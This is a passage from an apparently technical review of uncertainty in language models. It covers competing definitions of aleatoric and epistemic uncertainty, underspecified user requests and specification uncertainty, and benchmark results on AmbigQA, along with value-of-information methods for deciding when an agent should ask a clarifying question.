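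Bickford Smith and colleagues measured such errors with two simple statistical models, one for discrete and one for continuous data. They chose models that they could update exactly and that were certain to find the truth with enough data, so the errors couldn't come from poor approximations or a wrong model class. They trained the models on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and repeated each experiment 50 times. With few observations, the score could be a poor estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty, because a model that has seen little data can't simulate its future data accurately. The errors disappeared as the data accumulated. The researchers add that, in earlier studies with small datasets, assuming that all the uncertainty would eventually vanish would have been more accurate than using the score.

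Yet the score works well in practice for choosing which data to collect. In the experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues present, it led to better models than total entropy did, even though total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. They suggest that the score succeeds because it estimates how much the next observation will reveal about the parameters, which is what researchers need to know when they choose data a few examples at a time. The score was the more accurate estimate of this in their simple models, though they don't claim that this holds in every setting. If it does hold widely, the score's success in choosing data is no evidence that it measures "the reducible part" of uncertainty.

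### What still divides the two answers

Both answers now make reducibility relative to something the researcher has to state, and they share an equation. Bickford Smith and colleagues write a model's expected loss on real outcomes as the sum of "data dispersion" and a "discrepancy" between the model and reality, which are the Bayes risk and the excess risk under other names. But they don't count either as the model's uncertainty, a term they reserve for what follows from the model's own beliefs.

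The difference matters most when a model is overconfident. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads so often by luck that a model gives heads a probability of 0.9. Under logarithmic loss, the model's expected loss is 1.737 bits, of which 1 bit is Bayes risk and 0.737 bits are excess risk. In the risk-based version, the excess risk is the model's epistemic uncertainty, and further tosses will remove it. Under Bickford Smith and colleagues' definition, the model's uncertainty is 0.469 bits, and further tosses will raise it to 1 bit. Both descriptions are correct, but the first compares the model with the truth, while the second describes how the model's beliefs will change.

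A system can calculate the uncertainty in its own beliefs whenever it answers, but the result doesn't show whether the system is overconfident. Excess risk includes overconfidence, but the system can't calculate it without knowing the truth. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist on testing a model against outside data before trusting it. Those who define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk also need such data to check their estimates.

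Alamri and colleagues try to combine the two. They imagine drawing outcomes from the model's beliefs and scoring them with the true probabilities. They then divide the expected loss into three terms. Two are familiar: average entropy and the disagreement between models. The third, which they call grounding, is the gap between the averaged forecast and the true probabilities.

Suppose an agent is certain that every user means Britain, when half of them mean Japan. Its disagreement and entropy are both zero, but its grounding term is 1 bit. Calculating that term requires knowing how users are actually divided, so it identifies what is missing but does not help the agent detect it. Alamri and colleagues agree with Bickford Smith and colleagues that no term is epistemic merely because of its place in a formula. Whether a term would shrink depends on what changes, such as the amount of data or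 the size of the model.

The defenders' labels also show whether an uncertainty comes from chance or from a hidden fact, a distinction the decision-based framework doesn't make. This can matter when one hidden fact affects several answers, as with the release dates of the two films. But the framework can represent this shared effect without the labels if the unknown quantity *z* includes both dates, because the agent's beliefs about them are then linked.

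### Would the choice change a method?

Many decisions don't require the distinction. A system that only has to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong should rank them by total expected loss. Splitting that total into Bayes risk (aleatoric) and excess risk (epistemic) becomes useful when somebody else could do better. Suppose one case has a Bayes risk of 0.40 and an excess risk of 0.05, and another has a Bayes risk of 0.05 and an excess risk of 0.30. The first has the higher total, 0.45 against 0.35. But a specialist who knows the true probabilities would reduce the loss by 0.05 on the first case and by 0.30 on the second, so a system that can use such a specialist should hand over the second.

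Paplhám and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a system has to limit both its total loss and its regret on the cases it keeps, the best score for deciding which cases to keep is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic parts. Equal weights give the ordinary policy of withholding likely errors, and putting all the weight on the epistemic part gives the policy for handing cases to the specialist. This is a good argument for separating the two quantities, but it leaves open what to call them, since the decision-based framework would lead to the same hand-over by calculating how much consulting the specialist is expected to reduce the loss.

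Separating the two uncertainties helps little with current estimates, however. Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods on image datasets with labels from several people, using the spread of the labels as the true probabilities. On most datasets, total loss and regret ranked the images so similarly that one score was nearly enough. On two datasets where the rankings clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates typically shrank the gap between its better single estimate and the best possible policy by only 4 per cent on one and 9 per cent on the other.

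The choice of framework is more likely to change how a learner gathers data. Suppose a learner has to predict a coin that favours one side nine to one, but doesn't know which side. It may first toss either that coin or an unrelated coin that has either two heads or two tails. A toss of the unrelated coin provides 1 bit of information about the learner's unknowns, while a toss of the relevant coin provides only 0.531 bits. A learner that seeks the most information about all its parameters will therefore toss the unrelated coin, which doesn't improve the forecast. Starting from the decision avoids this mistake, because the learner then values each toss by how much it would improve the forecast. Bickford Smith and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments as evidence that choosing data to improve the predictions of interest can work better than choosing data to learn about parameters.

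Paplhám and colleagues found a related problem even when they used the true regret to choose which images to label. On one group of image datasets, labelling the images with the highest regret was generally no better than labelling random ones, and sometimes worse. On a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, it was better than random. On both, standard scores such as the entropy of the model's prediction generally selected more useful labels. A model can be badly wrong about an unusual image whose label would do little to improve its predictions on others. So a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty, in the sense of excess risk, can still be the wrong score for deciding what to learn next.

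Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers must state which decision an epistemic estimate is meant to support. Hüllermeier and Waegeman co-authored that paper, and Hüllermeier is also an author of the May 2026 defence, so at least one prominent defender has moved close to Bickford Smith and colleagues' position. A defender who states the quantity of interest, the available information and the possible observations would choose the same coin as Bickford Smith and colleagues. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" make it easy to omit these details, but researchers can't compute a number in the decision-based framework without them.

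The framework's inputs can be hard to supply. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that people often don't know what their loss function should be, and that estimates of future reductions in uncertainty rely on data simulated by the model itself. Those simulations tend to become less accurate further into the future. The framework prevents some confusion about what to measure, but the measurements can still be wrong.

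Kirchhof and colleagues concede, with good reason, that the two terms remain useful in training and in choosing which examples to label. In a training project, the inputs usually have a fixed format and "more data" means more labels of the same kind, so "reducible" has a clear meaning even if nobody spells it out. The results on choosing labels show that a clear meaning doesn't guarantee a good score. In a conversation, "reducible" has no default meaning, because the agent's next piece of information might come from a search or from the user's reply, or there might be none.

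## Is an unclear request a third kind of uncertainty?

Kirchhof and colleagues propose treating underspecification, meaning what a user leaves out, as a separate source of uncertainty. In task-underspecification, it is unclear what the user wants done. For example, someone who pastes a German sentence into a chat without comment might want a translation or a reply. In context-underspecification, the task is clear but a detail is missing, as in the question about the first Harry Potter film.

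They express the effect of an unknown task by averaging over the possible tasks *t*:

P(*y* | *x*) = ∫ P(*y* | *t*) P(*t* | *x*) d*t*

Here *x* is the text so far and *y* is the next token. With a short list of tasks, the integral becomes a sum. Suppose 70 per cent of people who paste a German sentence want a translation and 30 per cent want a reply. If a translation always begins with an English word and a reply does so 10 per cent of the time, the probability of an English word is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. The formula works only if *t* includes everything relevant in *x*, because a translation depends on the German sentence as well as the instruction. The same calculation covers missing details if each *t* is a possible complete question, such as the film question with "in Britain" or "in Japan" added.

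The two forms differ in who can resolve them. Kirchhof and colleagues expect that most users can explain what they want done, but a user, like the one with the quiz sheet, may not know the missing detail either. They call this source of uncertainty "neither strictly aleatoric nor epistemic". They want researchers to separate it from missing knowledge and from mere differences in wording, because each needs a different treatment.

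### How many ordinary questions are unclear?

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual evidence. Annotators searched for every plausible answer to 14,042 real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, and found more than one answer for 47 per cent of the training questions, 51 per cent of the development set and 56 per cent of the test set. Kirchhof and colleagues quote the test figure, but the test set contains a disproportionate number of difficult questions. The training figure is probably too low, because only one annotator worked on each of those questions and could miss answers. About half is a fairer estimate for this collection.

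In a sample of 100 questions, the most common problem (39 per cent) was an unclear reference to an event. One user asked in which season two characters in *Grey's Anatomy* get married, but they marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Another 23 per cent had an unclear name, such as "Clay Matthews", which two American football players share. The annotators noticed many of the ambiguities only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

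The Harry Potter question comes from this dataset. It is ambiguous because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001, then opened in both British and American cinemas on 16 November. An agent that asked only about the country could still give the wrong date.

The share of unclear questions also depends on the definition. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that a question is ambiguous only if its answers can't all be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because its answers, Tbilisi and Atlanta, conflict, but "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. By that criterion, earlier methods wrongly flagged 206 AmbigQA questions as ambiguous. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its listed answers are a peak, a state and a country. Lee and colleagues label 414 of the 1,679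 AmbigQA questions in their own benchmark as ambiguous, or about a quarter, though that selection may not be representative.

### Why better training doesn't remove it

Better training can't supply what the user left out, as the film question showed. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) offers some evidence from tests that gave models relevant documents with each question. The documents improved accuracy, but the best models still answered only 60 per cent of ambiguous questions correctly, compared with more than 70 per cent of unambiguous ones. For GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, the gap grew from 5.4 to 16.4 percentage points with the documents, probably because they supply missing knowledge but not the user's intent.

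Knowing more can even give a model a choice it did not have before. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only one of the films has only one answer to give. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a given model can produce. On AmbigQA, larger and more capable models produced more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of producing them all.

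Lee and colleagues reject definitions of this kind because the same question would change from ambiguous to unambiguous whenever someone updated the model. They are right about labelling a benchmark, but an agent has to act on the alternatives it knows about, so two models that receive the same question can face different problems.

### Averaging over clarifications

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned the averaging formula into a measurement. Their method has three steps:

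1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the prompt. For "Who is the president of this country?", one version adds that "this country" refers to the US, and others name other countries.
2. The model under test answers each version several times, and the answers are grouped by meaning.
3. The total entropy is divided into the variation between the clarified versions and the average entropy that remains within each version.

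With *C* for the clarification, the third step uses

H(*Y* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *C* | *X*) + E[H(*Y* | *X*, *C*)]

This is the standard formula for an ensemble, with clarifications in place of models, but Hou and colleagues swap the labels. They call the mutual information aleatoric because no amount of learning would let a model determine which country the user means. They assume that unclear input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, so they call the remainder epistemic, and they acknowledge that this use of "epistemic" departs from the traditional definition.

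They tested how well the mutual information identified ambiguous questions in a sample of 200 from AmbigQA, with GPT-3.5 answering them. The AUROC was 0.72 with clarifications from GPT-4 and 0.67 with clarifications from a small fine-tuned model, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy, the entropy over answers grouped by meaning. It rose to 0.90 with clarifications written by human annotators, so the quality of the clarifications was a major limit. They also built AmbigInst, a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions that is closer to task underspecification. The AUROC there was 0.81, compared with 0.66 for semantic entropy, probably because the ambiguities were more obvious than those in real search queries.

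Grouping answers by meaning treats any two answers as either the same or different. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) use degrees of similarity instead. They prove that total uncertainty can be divided in the same way for any concave measure of uncertainty, and choose the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics. To compute it, they make a table of the similarities between all pairs of answers, divide each entry by the number of answers, and take the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1.

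For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Two unrelated answers (*s* = 0) have an entropy of 1 bit, and two identical answers have an entropy of 0. If "extremely high" and "somewhat high" have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.469 bits. A method that puts the two answers in separate groups would give an entropy of 1 bit.

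Walha and colleagues keep Hou and colleagues' labels. In their example, a user asks who has won the most World Series in baseball, which could refer to a team or a player. If a model always gives one answer for the team and another for the player, all its uncertainty counts as aleatoric. On AmbigInst, their method had an AUROC of 0.86 with both models they tested, compared with 0.72 and 0.70 for the earlier method. On 200 AmbigQA questions, the figures were 0.69 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 and 0.60. With so few questions, these AUROCs have a standard error of about 0.04, so the AmbigQA results don't clearly show an improvement.

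### Three terms instead of two

Vashurin and colleagues object to calling the remainder epistemic, because an answer can still depend on chance after the user has explained the question. They start from the division of expected loss into Bayes risk and excess risk, then divide the Bayes risk again.

Let *Z* be the complete request that the user has in mind. If the user means *z*, the true probabilities of the answers are *p_z*. An agent that sees only the user's words faces the average of these distributions, *p*. Under logarithmic loss, its Bayes risk is the entropy H(*p*). If it could learn the user's meaning before answering, its expected Bayes risk would be the average of H(*p_z*) over the possible meanings. Vashurin and colleagues call this average the residual aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between the two Bayes risks is the specification uncertainty:

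specification uncertainty = H(*p*) − E[H(*p_Z*)]

This is the mutual information between the answer and the user's meaning. Adding the excess risk of a model that states the probabilities *q* gives three terms:

**expected loss = residual aleatoric + specification + epistemic**

or, in symbols,

E[H(*p_Z*)] + (H(*p*) − E[H(*p_Z*)]) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the excess risk under logarithmic loss. The derivation assumes that the possible answers are the same before and after clarification, since otherwise the two risks can't be compared. It also assumes that the user's original words give no further information once the meaning is known. The first assumption fits requests with missing details better than requests where the task itself is unknown, because possible translations have little in common with possible replies.

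Suppose a user asks whether it will rain tomorrow in the capital of Georgia. The chance of rain is 0.9 in Tbilisi and 0.1 in Atlanta, and people who ask this are equally likely to mean either city. The average chance of rain across the two cities is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Once the user names the city, 0.469 bits remain. The other 0.531 bits are specification uncertainty.

These figures are the same as those for the two models in the first section, where one model gave an answer a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.1. The arithmetic is the same, but the labels depend on what the two distributions represent.

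| What the two distributions represent | Label for the 0.531 bits | Label for the 0.469 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, in the standard formula | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Two meanings, as Hou and colleagues label them | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Two meanings, as Vashurin and colleagues label them | Specification | Residual aleatoric |

In the rain example, the second row would be misleading because it would suggest improving a forecaster that already knows the exact chance of rain in both cities. Vashurin and colleagues accept Hou and colleagues' labels only for questions that have a fixed answer once their meaning is known, such as when something was released.

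The epistemic term has been zero so far because the agent knows both forecasts and how many people mean each city. If it instead wrongly believes that nine in ten people mean Tbilisi, it gives rain a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Its expected loss rises to 1.380 bits, and the additional 0.380 bits are epistemic.

### What each term recommends

Vashurin and colleagues match each term with an action: clarification reduces the specification term, a better predictor reduces the epistemic term, and only declining to answer avoids the residual term. But clarification can also reduce the epistemic term. In the last example, the agent is wrong only about what people usually mean, so a reply from the user would remove both the specification and epistemic terms. The expected loss would fall from 1.380 to 0.469 bits, a reduction of 0.911 bits, compared with 0.531 bits of specification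 uncertainty.

A reply can also reduce the agent's uncertainty by less than the specification term. Suppose a user asks whether "the museum" is open today in a town with two museums, and the agent knows that exactly one is open but not which. The agent gives even odds. The specification uncertainty is 1 bit, because an ideal forecaster would know which museum is open and would need only the user's meaning. But after the user names the museum, the agent still gives even odds until it checks the opening hours. Specification uncertainty measures how much a clarification would reduce an ideal forecaster's uncertainty, which may differ from how much it would reduce the agent's.

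The same problem affects the estimates. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, Vashurin and colleagues substitute an ensemble of models, each treated as a candidate for the truth. The total entropy then divides as

H(*Y*) = H(*Y* | *Z*, *θ*) + I(*Y*; *Z* | *θ*) + I(*Y*; *θ*)

where *θ* is the model. The terms on the right are the residual aleatoric, specification and epistemic estimates. Suppose the museum agent has two models, one for each possibility about which museum is open. The formula assigns the whole bit to specification. An alternative estimate in their appendix, I(*Y*; *Z*), averages the models' forecasts before comparing the meanings, and it assigns nothing to specification. The first estimate is the value of clarification to someone who already knows which model is right. The second is its value to an agent that can ask the user but can't look anything up.

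### Why questions and answers can't reveal the split

Suppose a developer has millions of records, each containing the question "Will it rain tomorrow in the capital of Georgia?" and whether it rained the next day in the city the user meant. It rained in half of the records. If half of the users meant Atlanta and half meant Tbilisi, at least three explanations fit these records.

| Chance of rain in Tbilisi and Atlanta | Overall chance of rain | Specification (bits) | Residual aleatoric (bits) |
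|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

More records of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the overall chance, but they wouldn't show which of these explanations is right. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same averaging formula, points out that any distribution of answers can also be written as the result of a single interpretation. To distinguish them, the records would need to include something else, such as the city each user meant or the weather on two independent days for each user. If the chances stayed the same, the two days would match for 50 per cent of users under the first explanation, 82 per cent under the second and all of them under the third.

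Without such records, Vashurin and colleagues have to assume a distribution of meanings. They ask a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for five possible clarifications of each text. The method underestimates specification uncertainty if these clarifications are less varied than what people mean, and overestimates it if they are implausible. The methods of Hou and colleagues and of Walha and colleagues depend on generated clarifications in the same way.

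Tang and colleagues set three conditions for a good clarification. A clarification must have exactly one answer, that answer must also be valid for the original question, and two clarifications with the same answer count as one. Asking who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film meets the first condition but not the second, because the user asked about the snake. If every valid answer has at least one such clarification, valid answers and groups of equivalent clarifications match one to one.

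Tang and colleagues use this match as a check. A model proposes an answer, writes a clarified question that the answer would fit, and then answers that question from scratch. The method keeps only the answers that the model reliably gives again. In seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, this recovered the set of answers known to the model better than the alternatives did. But the first condition rules out questions about chance events. Naming the city doesn't determine whether it will rain, so the approach doesn't account for residual aleatoric uncertainty.

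### How well do the three terms work?

Vashurin and colleagues tested their measures on 1,971 AmbigQA questions, 1,141 of them ambiguous. They also used 1,000 questions about short passages, each paired once with the original passage and once with a version missing the key information. The table shows how well two scores identified the ambiguous questions and the damaged passages. "Ordinary total" is the total entropy of the ensemble's answers without clarifications.

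| Ensemble | AmbigQA: specification | AmbigQA: ordinary total | Damaged passages: specification | Damaged passages: ordinary total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of Gemma E2B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Versions of Gemma E4B | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Four different models | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

On AmbigQA, ordinary total uncertainty was no better than chance. Specification uncertainty was clearly better but far from reliable. Label errors, such as those Lee and colleagues found, would lower even a perfect detector's score.

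On the damaged passages, the advantage over ordinary total uncertainty was only 0.01 for two of the three ensembles. The difference between the datasets probably comes from the comparison cases. An undamaged passage usually contains the answer, so a model is rarely unsure unless the passage is damaged. AmbigQA has no passages, and a model may be just as unsure about an obscure fact as about an unclear question. Separating the terms is therefore most useful when unclear requests are mixed with hard ones.

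The results were similar for other kinds of input. When a synthetic voice read the passages aloud, specification uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for ordinary total uncertainty. For photographs, the task was to distinguish images with 30 per cent of their area hidden from images with 10 per cent hidden. Specification uncertainty scored 0.66 and 0.69 on two datasets, compared with 0.53 and 0.58 for the ordinary total. Of the three terms, only specification uncertainty consistently grew as a share of the total as more of the object was hidden.

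The three terms were less useful for finding wrong answers to clear questions. The residual aleatoric term did best of the three in five of six text settings, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.81 across all six. But ordinary total uncertainty, computed without clarifications, did better in every setting, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.84. So an agent that only has to identify its likely errors gains nothing from computing the three terms.

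The residual term's success also suggests that Hou and colleagues' label, "epistemic", describes it better than "aleatoric". The clear AmbigQA questions each have one right answer, so their true residual aleatoric uncertainty is zero, and a score that detects errors on them must be detecting missing knowledge. Vashurin and colleagues are right about what the term would measure for an ideal forecaster. For real models on factual questions, however, the estimate appears to measure mostly ignorance, because an ensemble's epistemic term misses whatever none of its members know.

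### Input, knowledge and decoding

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, sort uncertainty by the stage at which it arises. Input ambiguity comes from the prompt, knowledge gaps from what the model has learned, and decoding randomness from the way the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. They vary one stage at a time, hold the other two fixed, and compute the semantic entropy of the answers:

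- For input ambiguity, the model answers five paraphrases of the question.
- For knowledge gaps, five versions of the model, each fine-tuned from a different random starting point, answer the same question.
- For decoding randomness, one model answers the same question five times with random sampling.

A high score is meant to prompt a clarifying question, a search for more information, or a change in the sampling method, depending on the source of uncertainty. The scores don't add up to a total. Taparia and colleagues describe them as a diagnostic tool because the sources overlap. For instance, an ambiguous prompt can also make repeated samples more varied.

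They tested how well each score predicted wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test and model | Input | Knowledge | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

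The knowledge score was at chance on TriviaQA, where missing facts should cause many of the errors. The five versions of each model came from the same original model, so they probably shared most of its gaps. The input score did much better, but it may not measure ambiguity. One of Taparia and colleagues' example questions is which Lloyd Webber musical had its US premiere on 10 December 1993. The question is clear, but the model's answers varied between paraphrases and the input score was 0.72. A model that knew the answer would presumably give it however the question was worded, so the variation looks more like a sign of missing knowledge.

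Paraphrasing can also hide ambiguity. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) notes that a model has to understand a question before it can rephrase it, and that understanding an ambiguous question means settling on one reading. If all five paraphrases of the Georgia question refer to Atlanta, the answers will agree and the input score will be low. Clarification methods avoid this problem by asking for different readings, but they still depend on the generator to produce them.

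Of the three, only decoding randomness has no counterpart in the earlier sections, and it isn't uncertainty about the world. A developer can eliminate it by making the model always choose the most probable token, but a model that favours "Sydney" as the capital of Australia will then be wrong every time. Random sampling is useful because it shows how a model's probability is spread across possible outputs. Taparia and colleagues found that sampling methods predicted errors much better than methods that always follow the most probable path.

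### Replacement or subdivision?

Vashurin and colleagues divide aleatoric uncertainty into specification uncertainty and residual aleatoric uncertainty. The two add up to the Bayes risk, which is all of the aleatoric uncertainty for someone who has only the user's words. If the user has nothing left to clarify, specification uncertainty is zero and the familiar aleatoric and epistemic terms remain. Researchers who don't need the finer division still classify vague requests as aleatoric uncertainty, as *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) does for medical questions.

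Specification uncertainty can also be called epistemic, because the user has a particular meaning in mind and that meaning is a fact to be learned. Sale and colleagues and Young use the word in this way. The same 0.531 bits are therefore part of aleatoric uncertainty if the labels refer to a fixed input, and epistemic if they refer to hidden facts. Kirchhof and colleagues' phrase "neither strictly aleatoric nor epistemic" is accurate in that neither label is right under every definition, but it doesn't follow that both are wrong or that the uncertainty is a fundamentally new kind.

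A separate term is still useful because a single aleatoric score can't show whether a clarification would help. It may also help find errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding information about whether a question is ambiguous improved error prediction from uncertainty scores for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested. However, some of its methods need training questions that people have already labelled as ambiguous.

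The mathematics allows more than three terms. The rule that separates the user's meaning from the rest works for any unknown that an agent might learn, so one could add a fourth term for what a search would reveal and a fifth for the result of a medical test. The specification term already covers several sources of uncertainty, although its name suggests something in the user's mind. In Vashurin and colleagues' experiments, it also measures the effect of a deleted sentence or a hidden part of a photograph. An agent with access to the original document could recover the sentence without asking the user.

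## When should an agent ask, and what should it ask?

Separating sources of uncertainty is useful in practice because they call for different actions. An agent should ask the user when the request is unclear, look something up when it lacks a fact, and abstain or hedge when the outcome depends on chance. If the agent is still unsure after asking and searching, Kirchhof and colleagues want it to explain why, what the possible answers are and what further information would help.

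The wrong action wastes effort. For instance, an agent might ask the user for a missing fact, but Lin and colleagues warn that the user may not know it either. If the outcome depends on chance, the agent can only decide whether to answer, and they cite a rule for this that Chow proposed in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a smaller loss, λ. The agent should answer only if its best answer is correct with probability at least 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2, it answers when it is 90 per cent sure and abstains when it is 50 per cent sure.

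To follow this advice, a model has to know why it is uncertain. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 650 cases in which the obstacle was a missing document, an ambiguous question or a problem too hard for the model. The model had to choose between searching, asking the user and reasoning step by step. The best of six models chose correctly in 55 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 49 per cent. Always asking the user would have been correct in about 38 per cent. GPT-4o identified 76 per cent of the ambiguous questions but only 19 per cent of the cases with a missing document. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the best yoga class in New York but the available documents are about London, and the model may ask whether the user means London instead of searching for documents about New York.

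Liu and colleagues propose finding the cause of a model's uncertainty by having it write down the question it most needs answered. If that question has one factual answer, a search can find it. If several answers would fit, only the user can choose between them. If the model merely rephrases the original request, it probably hasn't understood the problem and should reason further.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test required them to name a cause. Newer agents can continue without asking, and they often do when they should ask.

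### What is a question worth?

An unclear request doesn't always justify a question. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have valued information by how much it is expected to improve a decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to language-model agents. Let *b* stand for the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, and V(*b*) for the expected benefit of the best action given those beliefs. A question *q* can receive various replies *y*, each of which would change the beliefs to *b_y*. Then:

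value of *q* = Σ p(*y* | *q*) V(*b_y*) − V(*b*)

The agent reduces this value by a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the largest positive result, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation until no question has a positive result.

Suppose again that users who ask about the first Harry Potter film are equally likely to mean Britain or Japan, and that eight in ten know which country they mean. An agent that answers immediately is right half the time. If it asks first, it is right whenever the user knows and half the time otherwise, so it is right with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Asking raises the probability of a right answer by 0.4, so it is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 0.4 of the value of a right answer.

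| Situation | Chance of being right now | Chance after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users evenly split, eight in ten know the country | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Users evenly split, two in ten know the country | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Nine in ten mean Britain, eight in ten know the country | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

The stakes matter as much as the probabilities. Suppose answering a question takes 1 point of effort from the user. If the right date is worth 1 point to someone chatting about films, the question is worth 0.4 points and the agent shouldn't ask. For someone drafting a contract, the date might be worth 10 points, which makes the question worth 4 points, so the agent should ask. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. With the same penalty per question, their agent kept questioning the patient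 for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it.

People seem to weigh similar things when choosing between acting and asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models that choice using expected regret, which is how much worse an immediate decision is likely to be than one made with full information. For the evenly split film question, the regret is 0.5. Asking a user who always knows the country would therefore be worth 0.5, and asking a less certain user would be worth less.

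The drawbacks of asking are harder to quantify. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, list the interruption, the delay while the agent waits for a reply, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. Dong and colleagues add privacy, since a question may lead a user to reveal symptoms or other sensitive details. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research from the 2000s showing that the effect of an interruption depends on when it comes. Waiting to ask may let the agent find the answer itself, but Lin and colleagues point out that an irreversible step taken before asking can remove the options that a reply would have opened up.

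An agent should also compare asking with acting first and accepting a correction. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in its calculation. Suppose every user knows the country, and correcting an answer takes as much effort as replying to a question. If the agent gives the British date and says so, only half of the users need to correct it, so answering first takes them half as much effort on average as asking would. This doesn't apply to actions that a correction can't undo, such as deleting files.

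### Choosing between questions

An agent usually has several questions to choose from. A common criterion is expected information gain, the amount by which the reply is expected to reduce entropy:

expected information gain = H(*Z*) − Σ p(*y* | *q*) H(*Z* | *y*)

Here *Z* is whatever the agent wants to find out. It is the user's intent in the version that Lin and colleagues describe, and the solution to the task in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025). The formula gives the mutual information between *Z* and the reply, so it has the same form as the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty.

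Suppose a user who asks the film question is equally likely to mean the London premiere on 4 November 2001, the British opening on 16 November, the American opening on the same day, or a Japanese opening on another date. The user's meaning has an entropy of 2 bits, but the date has only 1.5 bits because two of the meanings share a date. An agent that has to answer now should say 16 November, which will be right half the time.

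| Question | Information about the meaning (bits) | Information about the date (bits) | Chance of being right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country do you mean? | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Do you mean the London premiere? | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Do you mean the American opening? | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.5 |

The two yes-or-no questions provide the same amount of information about the user's meaning, but only the one about the premiere improves the answer. If the agent asks about the American opening and the user says yes, the agent gives the date it would have given anyway. If the user says no, three dates are equally likely. The agent gains nothing either way, so the question isn't worth asking even if it is only slightly inconvenient. Asking about the premiere improves the answer as much as asking for the country does, although it provides less information.

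An agent that seeks information for its own sake will therefore ask too many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two criteria on 2,000 ambiguous questions from the AmbigQA collection. With GPT-5.4-mini as the model and no chance for the user to correct the answer, two methods that aim to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as their own, and the one based on information gain was slightly more accurate. But these two methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as theirs did.

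Information gain also guides the choice of training examples in active learning, where the goal is to improve the model on all future inputs. The most useful labels there are informative about many other cases, whereas a clarifying question only needs to resolve what one user means in one conversation. A good clarifying question can therefore be a poor choice of training data, because the reply "Japan" may settle this user's request completely while revealing almost nothing about what the next user will mean.

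### Can a language model do the calculation?

Nobody supplies these probabilities with a real request, so the agent has to estimate them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a language model for each part:

1. The model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
2. It writes candidate questions.
3. It plays the part of a user with each meaning and predicts the reply.
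4. It updates the weights after each imagined reply and estimates how good the best available action would then be.
5. The agent asks the best question if this improvement exceeds the cost, and otherwise acts.

*CLAIM* (2026) estimates information gain more directly. Several language models answer the request before and after a simulated reply to each candidate question. The method groups their answers by meaning and selects the question whose reply lowers the entropy of those answers most. It uses such selections as training data.

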